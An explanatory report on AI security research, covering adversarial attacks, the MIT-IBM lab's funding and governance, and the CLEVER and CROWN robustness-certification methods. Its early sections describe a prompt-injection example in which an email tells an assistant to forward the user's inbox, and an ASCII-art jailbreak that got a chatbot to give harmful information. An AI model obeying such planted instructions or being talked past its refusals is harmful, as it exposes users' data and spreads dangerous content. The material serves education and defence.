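# How universities and technology firms collaborate on AI security

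## What is AI security, and what do universities and firms each bring to it?

AI security means protecting AI systems from deliberate attack. An attacker may alter an input so that a system gives a wrong answer, corrupt the data it learns from, copy the system, or extract private information from it. Universities and large technology firms do much of the research on these attacks, and they often work together. IBM, for example, pays for a laboratory that it runs with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it built a widely used software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, with some support from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Researchers who share tools, tests and funders may also come to agree on which problems deserve work, so how these partnerships operate can affect which defences get built.

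AI security is easy to confuse with the use of AI to defend ordinary software, such as a program that scans network traffic for signs of a break-in. In December 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidelines that treat securing AI systems, defending networks with AI and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as three overlapping tasks. Vanderbilt University's *Final Report* (2020), on a US government workshop of June 2019, makes a similar distinction between "Security of AI" and "AI for Cybersecurity". A malware detector built on machine learning involves both, because it defends a computer but is also a target. Researchers have found ways to get malicious programs past a commercial one.

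The attacks described here exploit what a model has learned from data. An ordinary software flaw is usually a coding mistake that a programmer can find and correct, but with these attacks there may be no single faulty line to fix.

### The main attacks

Researchers commonly describe four classic attacks. In evasion, the attacker alters the input to a trained model. Black and white stickers on a road sign can make an image classifier misread it, and printed eyeglass frames can make a face-recognition system mistake one person for another. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data. A spammer might send messages full of ordinary words so that a filter that learns from incoming mail starts to misclassify legitimate email. In extraction, the attacker copies a model by querying it. A competitor might put thousands of questions to a paid online service and train a cheap imitation on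 the answers. In inference, the attacker recovers private training data or facts about it. If a hospital trained a model on the records of patients with a certain disease, an attacker might work out that a particular person's record was included, and therefore that the person had the disease.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard reference, sorts attacks by whether they damage a system's availability, the integrity of its answers, or privacy. It classes extraction as a privacy attack on the model. It also covers attacks that the four-part list leaves out, such as inputs chosen to waste a system's energy and time.

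Language models introduced two more kinds of attack. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model processes on someone's behalf. For example, a person might ask an email assistant to summarise the day's messages, one of which tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A jailbreak is an input, usually written by the user, that gets a model to give output its developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that refused a request when a forbidden word was in plain English, but supplied harmful information when the word was drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters.

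### Threat models and adaptive attacks

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. What the attacker knows has the most effect on the technique they use. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output. A black-box attacker can only send queries and look at the replies. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters.

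Restricting attackers to queries gives a model only limited protection. If the service returns confidence scores, an attacker can use them to estimate which changes to an input would do the most damage. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that the model already gets wrong and make it gradually more like the original input, keeping only changes that leave the model's answer wrong. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and use the resulting inputs against the real target, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

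An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. Some defences, for example, hide the gradient, a calculation that attackers use to work out how to change each input value. These defences stop attacks that rely on the gradient but fail against an attacker who approximates it. One research team circumvented 13 published defences by tailoring its attacks to each one. Mathematical guarantees are rare, so the main evidence for most defences is that nobody has broken them yet, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard people have tried.

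### A perturbation budget, worked through

Most research on evasion with images limits the attacker by a perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that a test allows. A common choice is 8/255. Computers usually store the red, green and blue values of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers divide them by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight steps, so a value of 100 may end anywhere between 92 and 108. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values (32 × 32 × 3), and the attacker may change all of them.

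If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, with ε = 8/255. This is called an L∞ budget. It limits how much each value can change, but the attacker may change all 3,072 at once. An L2 budget instead limits the straight-line distance between the two images, so the attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Changing every value by the full ε gives an L2 distance of 0.0314 × √3,072, or about 1.74.

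Each value has up to 17 possible settings, so one small picture can have as many as 17 to the power of 3,072 permitted variants, a number with about 3,780 digits. No test can try them all, so researchers run attacks that search for a harmful variant and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. A stronger attack can only lower that figure. The alternative is certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer.

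A budget makes results comparable, but it also limits the study to one kind of attacker. The stickers on the road sign break the 8/255 rule because they turn a few patches from red to black. In *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning Vision Document*, a report from a workshop of US and German researchers, McDaniel, Holz and colleagues (2021) found no agreement in the field on which threat models were realistic. They also doubted that discussing measures such as these budgets would produce a universal one.

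### Origins, to 2017

Theoretical work on learning from corrupted data goes back at least to 1988. In 2004, two groups showed how to get past simple spam filters by altering messages. Researchers then demonstrated poisoning attacks on systems that detect computer worms in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. This work concerned fairly simple models and drew limited attention.

That changed in 2013, when two groups independently found a general method for fooling learned classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) came from one of these groups, which had three researchers at Google, three at New York University (one of them also at Facebook) and one at the University of Montreal. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r, measured by its L2 length, such that the network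 assigned l to x + r and all pixel values stayed between 0 and 1. An exact answer was too hard to compute, so they used an approximation that traded off the size of the change against the network's error on the chosen label.

The method worked on every network Szegedy and colleagues tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a row of altered pictures "ostrich", though the changes were barely visible. They named such inputs adversarial examples. To rule out simple sensitivity to noise, they compared adversarial changes with random noise on images of handwritten digits. A classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits almost unreadable to people, but adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

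The altered images also caused errors in networks they weren't designed to attack. Images built against one small network caused errors in 20.3% of cases on a different one, which made no errors under somewhat larger random noise. Rates between other pairs ranged from about 2% to 87%. Although uneven, this transfer showed that an attacker might not need access to the target network. The problem persists. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with a picture of a panda that a network identifies correctly until someone makes changes too small to see.

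The original search for adversarial examples was slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J), where J is the model's error and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the input x. The method changes every input value by ε, the maximum allowed, in whichever direction increases the error. It made attacks fast enough to generate during training, which made adversarial training practical. In this defence, the model learns from attacked images with their correct labels.

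A research group could report high accuracy under attack because its model was robust or because it had programmed the attack badly, and readers could not tell which. *cleverhans v0.1* (Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) introduced a shared library of attack code to solve this problem. The paper describes the library, CleverHans, as a collaboration between OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Pennsylvania State University. Google contributed indirectly, through a doctoral fellowship for Nicolas Papernot, and the US Army Research Laboratory sponsored the research. The first version contained one attack, the fast gradient sign method, and one defence, adversarial training. Users were to report the version number, the attack and its settings. Any bug fix that changed benchmark results would trigger a new major version.

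The library's name refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the answer from its questioner's body language. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared the horse to models that get the right answer for the wrong reason. He also promised too much when he told readers that benchmarking with the library would let them be sure their model was robust to the best known attacks. Shared code removes doubt about whether the attacks were implemented properly, but a fixed set of attacks contains none designed for a new defence. By 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, had bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples.

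### What each side has

Firms run the systems that people attack, so they see what attackers do. The face-recognition service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and other methods. In another case that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not confidently classify, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none of them seems to have used the optimisation methods common in the research literature. An outsider with only public datasets could not have learned this.

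Firms also have computing power and money. Saurabh Bagchi, a professor of computer engineering at Purdue University, compares universities and firms in *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?*, a two-part essay in Communications of the ACM. He estimates that training a large model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, which is more than any university group can afford. He also estimates that a research scientist at Google DeepMind starts at around $150,000 a year, compared with $25,000 to $35,000 for a doctoral student at a leading US university.

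His case for universities begins with students, who arrive every year, learn fast and will work for a few years on low pay. He argues that computing power matters less than it seems, because companies such as Meta and Google have released trained models that academics can adapt at a fraction of the original cost. This is a fair point, but it means a university group has full access only to the models that firms choose to release. For other models, it has roughly the same access as a black-box attacker.

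Bagchi gives most weight to freedom of speech. In the second part of the Communications of the ACM essay, he says that companies often forbid their staff, openly or tacitly, to look for holes in the products that earn the money, while academics build their reputations by finding them. He gives examples but no count of suppressed findings, and as an academic he has a stake in the answer. Still, the incentive he describes is plausible, and it complicates the obvious solution of working in both places. Bagchi thinks a joint post is the best arrangement for AI research in general, but says it leaves limited room for security work because a company affiliation can bring the company's restrictions with it. He also grants that a fix almost always needs both sides, since only the firm can put it into the product.

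CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop with Stanford University in July 2022. Based on the workshop, it urged firms that deploy AI to share information about attacks, and academic specialists to work more closely with security practitioners.

Cooperation takes several forms:

- **Joint laboratories:** a firm pays for a research unit and runs it with a university, as Intel has done with the Technical University of Darmstadt since 2011.
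- **Shared software:** teams publish attacks, defences and measurements as free code, as with CleverHans.
- **Public programmes:** a government agency such as DARPA pays company and university teams to work on one problem.
- **Benchmarks and contests:** organisers fix the tasks, rules and scores, and anyone may enter a defence or an attack.
- **Co-written papers and standards:** the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has authors from two governments, Northeastern University and the technology firm Cisco.
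- **Fellowships and posts:** firms support students and host visiting academics, and some stay; Papernot was at Google by 2019.
- **Released models and data:** firms publish trained models that university groups can take apart.
- **Agenda-setting meetings:** the US National Academies, for one, run a forum where academia, industry and government discuss research priorities.

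## How does the joint MIT and IBM laboratory choose and pay for its research?

IBM and MIT founded their joint laboratory in September 2017 as the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and renamed it the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab in 2026. IBM planned to invest $240 million over ten years, according to the founding announcement published by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, *IBM and MIT to pursue joint research in artificial intelligence*. The laboratory works on AI in general, including drug discovery, robots and revenue forecasts, so a project on protecting AI systems from attack competes with these for money.

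Neither the founders' mention of cybersecurity nor the laboratory's location made AI security a priority. The founders mentioned cybersecurity, alongside health care, as an industry that AI could serve. The laboratory started at IBM's research site in Cambridge, which shared premises with the headquarters of IBM Security, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *IBM and MIT to pursue joint research in artificial intelligence*.

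### Where the money comes from

IBM's $240 million over ten years averages $24 million a year, but MIT (2021) reported that the laboratory spent only $9.4 million in the 2020–21 academic year. MIT's departments and research centres administered $8.1 million of that. The rest of IBM's contribution probably goes on expenses outside the university's accounts, such as IBM researchers' salaries.

By 2021, seven other companies, including Samsung, Wells Fargo and the medical device maker Boston Scientific, had joined as members and brought in a further $30 million. Each had between one and five active research projects. In its *Annual Report* (2022), the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab offered members licences to selected inventions, help recruiting students, and the chance to "drive project direction around your use cases and data".

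One member, for example, wanted to automate quality inspection but would have had to train hundreds of models, one for each product line. The laboratory's researchers found a way to adapt a model from one line to another. Their prototype needed 70% less training data, and a pilot began at the member's plant after 16 months. Membership is the most direct way for a company to choose a problem for the laboratory. The aims that MIT listed for the seven members in 2021 were improvements to their own businesses, such as better construction monitoring and more efficient gas plants, and none concerned attacks on AI.

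### How a proposal is selected

MIT and IBM share control of the main research programme. Each appoints a director (Aude Oliva for MIT and David Cox for IBM) and has a chair, and MIT also has a co-chair. In 2021 a steering committee of two MIT professors and two IBM research managers advised them. Experts from both institutions reviewed each proposal and the committee discussed it. The proposals were then ranked, and the chairs made the final decision. In its first four years the laboratory received more than 330 proposals and awarded 125 grants, a success rate of just under 38%.

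The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Call for Proposals* (2026) requires every project to have one leader from MIT and one from IBM, and allows only staff of the two institutions to take part. A typical budget is $150,000 to $300,000 for one year. Applicants had from 4 May to 15 June 2026 to apply, the laboratory promised decisions by 17 August, and projects were due to start on 1 September. The laboratory expects to hold two calls a year.

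The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Project Proposal* (2026) form requires five pages describing a year of research, with technical details, milestones and deliverables. Applicants who have held an earlier award must also list the papers, patents and presentations it produced. Successful applicants submit a final report of three to five pages and help review other people's proposals.

Each project needs joint leaders, so an MIT professor and an IBM researcher must agree to work together before either can apply. Applicants without a partner can ask Kenney Ng, an IBM scientist who manages the research programme, to help them find one. Either side can therefore block an idea before any reviewer reads a proposal, although MIT's researchers can still look for money elsewhere.

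The length of the grants may also affect what people propose. In 2021 the laboratory ran both single-year and multi-year projects, but the 2026 call covers only one year, while a doctorate takes about five. A student who depends on this money has a reason to choose work that will produce results within months. Building a defence and giving other people time to try to break it can take longer.

### Who owns the results

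According to CIOL's 2017 article *IBM and MIT team up for a new joint AI lab*, MIT and IBM jointly own the laboratory's intellectual property, and IBM has an option to use it in commercial products. Inside Philanthropy's *Big Names, Big Funding*, also from 2017, called the terms not completely clear and credited the news site VentureBeat with the report of joint ownership. Joint ownership is likely, but these are journalists' summaries of a contract, and they omit details such as whether IBM may delay publication and for how long.

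The partners expect to publish their research. Anantha Chandrakasan, then MIT's dean of engineering and the laboratory's first MIT chair, said in an interview published by MIT (2017) that the work would lead to scholarship, licensed technology, open-source releases and start-ups. According to the laboratory's 2022 annual report, MIT and IBM researchers conceive, publish and patent work together.

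### Output, and how much of it concerns security

IBM (2026) gave these totals for the laboratory since 2017:

| What the partners counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Research projects funded | over 210 |
| MIT faculty members involved | over 150 |
| IBM researchers involved | over 200 |
| Peer-reviewed articles | over 1,500 |
| Students and postdoctoral researchers funded | more than 500 |

*MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*, the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's summary of the same period, also reports 61 patent disclosures and 54 innovations that member companies put to use.

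The partners made these counts themselves and published them while promoting the laboratory. In 2021 MIT counted about 130 peer-reviewed papers that MIT and IBM researchers had written together. The later figure for articles covers everything the projects "led to", which may include many articles with authors from only one side. The more than elevenfold difference between the two figures, five years apart, is therefore not a reliable measure of growth in joint work.

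None of the totals lists security separately, so its share is unknown. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Annual Report* (2025), which covers 2023 and 2024, gives a rough idea by describing 11 selected projects, on subjects such as wildlife monitoring, pricing and drug discovery. None is about defending a model against an attacker, although one is about measuring when a language model's answers are unreliable. Elsewhere, the report mentions a chip that protects health data on phones from two kinds of hardware attack.

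Earlier documents show a similar pattern. The 2022 report lists models that resist adversarial attacks among the laboratory's aims, and "robustness" is one of more than twenty topics on a map of the laboratory's research. But none of the eight projects the report describes in detail is about attacks. The closest is a project on synthetic data with formal privacy guarantees, which is relevant to the inference attacks described earlier. One of four undergraduate projects that MIT picked out in 2021 involved finding and fixing weaknesses in AI models that process computer code.

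Highlights are a poor sample because communications staff choose them to interest readers and sponsors. The laboratory has certainly supported more security research than they show, including work on CLEVER and CROWN, two methods for measuring robustness. A reliable figure would require classifying all 210 projects. The current evidence supports only the claim that security has been a regular but minor subject.

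### Irene Ko's path

The joint laboratory funded Ching-Yun (Irene) Ko's doctoral research at MIT on trustworthy AI, a broad label that covers fairness and accuracy as well as resistance to attack. In *From MIT to IBM, expediting AI and quantum deployment* (Hinkel, 2026), Ko says she worked with IBM researchers on the topic "from day 1 in my PhD, because it was funded by MIT-IBM". Her MIT supervisor, Luca Daniel, and Pin-Yu Chen, a scientist at IBM, helped to set the direction of her work. She joined IBM Research after graduating in 2024.

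Much of her early research concerned certified robustness, starting with mathematical guarantees for recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text. She then turned to randomised smoothing, a method that adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. According to the 2025 annual report, she found that smoothing could make a model noticeably less fair to some classes of input. She also interned once at the laboratory and twice at IBM.

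Her later work stayed close to IBM's interests. *vLLM-Hook*, a July 2026 paper by Ko, Chen and Ng, presents a software plug-in that lets developers watch and change a language model's internal signals while it runs. Developers can use it to estimate whether an input contains a prompt injection. Ng is the IBM scientist who helps applicants find partners.

Ko had probably begun working on her topic before the laboratory paid for it. Her personal page, *Ching-Yun (Irene) Ko @ MIT*, lists a 2019 paper on certifying the robustness of recurrent networks, published in the year she started at MIT. Ngai Wong, with whom she had worked as a master's student in Hong Kong, was a co-author, as was Daniel, but Chen was not. IBM's money may therefore have gone to her because she already knew the subject.

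The funding did not confine her to it either. In 2021 her listed interests included medical imaging, and that summer she interned at IBM, working on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. She told the laboratory for its annual report that she did not restrict herself to one topic.

Ko's case shows that a company can affect a student's research without giving orders. The laboratory paid for her to work alongside IBM specialists for five years, and those specialists helped decide what she did next. She has said that she chose IBM because she enjoyed the collaboration.

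One case cannot show how often this happens, or what she would have studied with other funding. It is also a favourable case, because Lauren Hinkel, who wrote the article, works for the laboratory, and all three researchers she profiled went on to join IBM. A fair test would compare students the laboratory funded with similar students whose proposals it turned down.

### The reorganisation of 2026

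On 29 April 2026 IBM and MIT announced the change to the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. It has three areas, each with one leader from MIT and one from IBM:

- **AI:** Jacob Andreas (MIT) and Kenney Ng (IBM)
- **Algorithms:** Vinod Vaikuntanathan (MIT) and Vasileios Kalantzis (IBM)
- **Quantum computing:** Aram Harrow (MIT) and Hanhee Paik (IBM)

Oliva and Cox remain directors. IBM will increase its investment but did not disclose the amount to journalists who visited in May, according to El Español's *Dentro del laboratorio de IBM en el MIT*.

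In IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, Cox explained the change by saying that the laboratory's few quantum projects were mostly theoretical when it opened, and that the field has since become much more practical. IBM also has a commercial interest, since it plans by 2029 to deliver a quantum computer that can correct its own errors.

Security is not one of the three areas. The closest reference in the announcement is to AI systems for businesses, where "reliability, transparency, and trust are essential". The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Fundamental Computing Science for an Evolving World* places "robust and trustworthy" AI under governance, transparency and open ecosystems. These goals overlap with security but do not require it. A system can be reliable in ordinary use and still fail under attack, because an attacker looks for the rare inputs that cause errors.

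Researchers can still propose security projects under the AI heading, and Ko's current work would fit there. These proposals must now compete with work on efficient language models, new programming methods and AI agents for business, all of which the partners name as goals. Whether security receives less support will depend on which projects the partners fund, and the first projects under the new rules were due to start only in September 2026.

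### Real problems and new business

IBM's representatives told El Español that the company does not want to change universities or tell them how to do research. They said one of the greatest compliments they get from MIT is that IBM brings real problems from its work with businesses and raises questions professors would not otherwise have considered. Cox says one MIT professor likes the partnership because IBM drives him toward interesting problems. Cox adds that solving them usually produces general scientific insights. Both accounts are IBM's retelling of what people at MIT said, and neither names the professors.

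During the same visit, IBM's representatives said that the laboratory produces new businesses for IBM and that the company had found a formula for getting business value from academic partnerships. The laboratory's results support these claims. Cox told the Mexican business magazine Expansión that a good portion of watsonx, IBM's AI platform for businesses, came from the laboratory. The 2025 annual report says that a significant part of the research led to improvements in watsonx and in Granite, IBM's family of language models.

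IBM can leave methods and conclusions to the professors and still influence which questions they take up, through its joint project leaders and its share of the final decision. The results can also be useful outside IBM. Researchers at the laboratory developed ways to compress language models so that they need less memory, which lowers IBM's costs and helps smaller organisations run models on their own equipment.

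The interests of MIT and IBM are more likely to diverge in security research. IBM gains more from a defence that it can build into Granite than from a paper that shows customers how to break Granite. Under the joint-leader rule, an IBM researcher would have to help lead that study, and IBM's chair would have a say in approving it. Nothing in the laboratory's published record suggests that IBM has refused such a proposal, but that record does not include proposals that the laboratory rejected or that researchers decided not to write.

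## What methods for measuring robustness came from MIT and IBM, and how do they work?

In 2018 researchers at MIT, IBM and two campuses of the University of California published two methods for measuring how much an attacker must change an input before a neural network gets it wrong. CLEVER estimates that amount, and CROWN proves a lower bound on it. University groups later built CROWN into alpha-beta-CROWN, the program that won the 2026 international contest for verifying neural networks.

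Attacking a classifier to test it gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that can fool it. If the best available attack succeeds by moving an image a distance of 0.8, a better one might need only 0.1. A defender needs a lower bound, meaning a distance within which no attack can succeed.

### The bound behind CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The eight authors worked at MIT, IBM, the University of California, Davis, and the Chinese technology firm Tencent.

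A classifier scores every class and picks the one with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the top class's score and a rival's, and the classifier errs when an attacker pushes the margin below zero. How far the attacker must move the input depends on the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest rate at which the margin can change anywhere near the original input. If the margin is 2 and the constant is 4, the margin can fall by at most 4 for each unit of distance, so the attacker must move the input by at least 2/4 = 0.5.

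The full bound repeats this for every rival class j and takes the smallest result:

safe distance = min over j of [f_c(x₀) − f_j(x₀)] / L_j

Here x₀ is the original input, f_c and f_j are the scores of the top class and the rival, and L_j is the Lipschitz constant of the gap between them. A second rival with a margin of 3 and a constant of 10 would reduce the safe distance in the example to 0.3, even though its score is further behind. The bound works for any of the usual distance measures, provided the steepness is measured to match. For an L∞ budget, the steepness is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

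The margin is easy to calculate, but finding the constant would mean checking the gradient at every nearby point. That is impossible for a standard image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because it has 150,528 values. Weng and colleagues therefore sampled 1,024 random points around the image, calculated the size of the gradient at each, and kept the largest. They did this 500 times, which took 512,000 gradients for one image and one rival class.

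The largest gradient in a sample is probably still smaller than the true maximum. To estimate the true maximum, Weng and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. According to this theory, the maxima of large samples, if they settle into any pattern, follow one of three families of distribution. One of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper limit. They fitted it to their 500 maxima and used its upper limit as their estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

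A statistical test found no significant mismatch between the distribution and the samples for nearly all the images. This supports the method less than it seems to, because the test cannot detect a steep region that no sample reached.

They then compared the score with real attacks on 11 networks. On an undefended network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the average CLEVER score was 0.072. This was below the average L2 distance at which Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded, 0.195, as a lower bound should be. On Inception-v3, a much larger image classifier, the attack succeeded at a distance smaller than the score for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. The score was therefore not a lower bound for those images, although Weng and colleagues noted that the discrepancies were fairly small. On two other large networks, this happened for at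 most 4% of images.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

In April 2018, Ian Goodfellow, then at Google, objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" (Goodfellow, 2018). If something hides a network's steep gradients, the sampled values will be too low and the score too high. Suppose the margin is 2 and the true constant is 40, so the formula guarantees a safe distance of 0.05. If the constant estimated from the samples is 4, CLEVER gives 0.5, ten times the guaranteed distance.

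Goodfellow's example was a network with an added first step that rounds every input value to one of 255 levels. The rounding hardly changes the picture, and the network is as easy to fool as before. But its output is now a staircase, flat between the levels with a jump at each one, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Random samples land on the flat parts, and the network appears perfectly robust. CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a narrow, steep ramp. The narrower the ramps, the less likely a sample is to land on one.

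Gradients can also vanish by accident. Some networks use sigmoid units, whose S-shaped response is nearly flat at both ends, where a computer may round a very small gradient to zero. Goodfellow's most practical complaint was that a user who gets a good CLEVER score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

Six researchers from MIT, IBM and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), five of whom had worked on the original paper, replied in October with *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They argued that CLEVER avoids a saturated final layer by using the network's raw scores, and that random sampling may escape regions where the gradient is hidden. For layers like the staircase, they adopted Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, in which the evaluator runs the input through the real network but calculates the gradient as if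 a smooth function had replaced that layer. In the example, the sampled slopes would then be near 40 and the score would fall to about 0.05. The researchers demonstrated the technique on a network with 121 layers.

The reply deals with the staircase, but CLEVER can still fail without warning, because the evaluator must know which layer is hiding the gradient. Goodfellow had already accepted that users who knew what was hiding it might get reasonable estimates. CLEVER is therefore useful for comparing networks that nobody has designed to defeat it, but it cannot guarantee that any of them is safe. The five researchers who developed CROWN had all worked on CLEVER, and in the CROWN paper they state that the CLEVER score "is not a certified lower bound". IBM Research's *Preparing deep learning for the real world*, an article for a general audience, nevertheless presents CLEVER as part of the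 company's work on certification.

### How CROWN proves a bound

In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) at UCLA, MIT and IBM measured robustness with proofs instead of sampling. Huan Zhang, a UCLA student, did the work as an intern at IBM, and the joint laboratory partly funded the two MIT authors, Tsui-Wei Weng and Luca Daniel.

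Calculating the exact size of the smallest harmful change is possible only for very small networks. An earlier program, Reluplex, could take several hours on a network of 300 units. CROWN is faster because it calculates only a size below which changes are certain to be safe, which may be smaller than the true limit.

Most of a network's arithmetic is multiplication and addition, which is easy to bound. Nonlinear units are harder to bound. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. CROWN bounds each nonlinear unit's output with two straight lines, one from above and one from below.

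Suppose that for every input within the budget, the value z entering a ReLU lies between −1 and 3. The ReLU outputs 0 at z = −1 and 3 at z = 3. The upper line joins these two points, so its slope is 3/4 and its equation is y = 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0 the line gives 0.75, while the ReLU outputs 0.

The lower line can be a·z for any slope a between 0 and 1. CROWN uses a slope of 1 if the range extends at least as far above zero as below it, and a slope of 0 otherwise. Here it uses 1, so the lower line is z, and the area between the line and the unit's true output is 0.5. A slope of 0 would leave an area of 4.5. Fast-Lin, an earlier method by several of the same researchers, gives both lines the same slope, 0.75 in this case, which leaves an area of 1.5. If the range of z does not cross zero, the unit behaves as a straight line, so there is no error.

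CROWN then works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with its lower line where the unit raises the margin and its upper line where the unit reduces it. At the input, this leaves a single linear expression that the true margin can never fall below. Simple arithmetic gives the lowest value of that expression within the budget. If that value is above zero, no attack within the budget can succeed.

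A network with one unit shows the whole procedure, including how it can fail. Let the original input be x = 0 and let the attacker change it by up to 2. The unit receives z = x + 1, which lies between −1 and 3 as before, and the margin is ReLU(z) − 0.5x − 0.2. CROWN replaces the unit with z:

margin ≥ (x + 1) − 0.5x − 0.2 = 0.5x + 0.8

At x = −2 this lower bound is −0.2, so CROWN cannot certify a budget of 2. It can certify any budget below 1.6. Yet the true margin is never below 0.3, so no change to x, however large, would cause an error. When CROWN fails to certify an input, the network may be vulnerable or the lines may be too loose.

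Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN certified distances up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did and could handle a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. It also works for units with curved responses, such as the sigmoid, which it encloses with tangents and chords. The certified distances were still tiny. For a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the average L∞ distance was 0.00169. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is less than half of one colour step, whereas the common budget of 8/255 is eight steps.

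MIT and IBM researchers extended this kind of certification to other types of network and other changes to the input. IBM Research lists CNN-Cert, which certifies the convolutional networks used on images, and a method that covers changes such as rotating a picture or shifting its colours.

### From CROWN to alpha-beta-CROWN

The two Greek letters in alpha-beta-CROWN stand for two ways of tightening CROWN's bounds. Alpha is the slope of the lower line. CROWN sets it with a fixed rule, but any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid proof, so a program can search for the one that gives the best result. In the one-unit network, a slope of 0.5 gives

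margin ≥ 0.5(x + 1) − 0.5x − 0.2 = 0.3

for every x, which is the exact answer. A poor search can only produce a weaker bound, never a false one.

In larger networks, even the best slopes may leave the bound below zero. The program then picks a unit whose range crosses zero and splits the problem into two cases, z < 0 and z ≥ 0. In each case the unit is exactly linear. This strategy is called branch and bound. The difficulty is making the program use the condition that defines each case. When z < 0 in the example, the unit outputs 0 and the margin is −0.5x − 0.2. A program that ignored the condition would consider x = 2 and get a margin of −1.2, although z < 0 rules out any x above −1.

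*Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced a way to include the condition without a slow general-purpose solver. In the case z < 0, it adds β·z to the expression, where β ≥ 0. Because z is negative, this never raises the expression, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5, the expression becomes −0.5x − 0.2 + 0.5(x + 1) = 0.3. In the case z ≥ 0, the program subtracts β·z and again gets 0.3, so both cases are safe and the proof is complete.

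With enough splits, the program can settle any question about a ReLU network, but each split can double the number of cases, so 20 splits could produce more than a million. To handle them, alpha-beta-CROWN runs many cases at once on graphics processors. Later additions tighten the bounds further and extend the splitting to units other than ReLUs.

By this stage the work had moved away from MIT and IBM. Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, who was at UCLA when CROWN appeared, worked on both the alpha and beta methods. None of CROWN's three MIT and IBM authors co-wrote any of the later papers on which the program's developers say it is built. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists five institutions behind the program: the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, UCLA, Drexel, Duke and RWTH Aachen. Everyone on the 2026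 team was from Illinois, including Zhang, its faculty adviser.

### Results in the VNN-COMP contest

Researchers founded VNN-COMP in 2020 to compare verification programs on equal terms. Each task consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A program earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers run every program on rented machines of equal cost, then rescale the points so that the best program in each group of tasks gets 100.

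The contest is growing. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 programs. The main track had 24 groups of tasks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. These were the top four:

| Program | Institution | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
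|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | Illinois and four others | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | CEA-List, Université Paris-Saclay | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |

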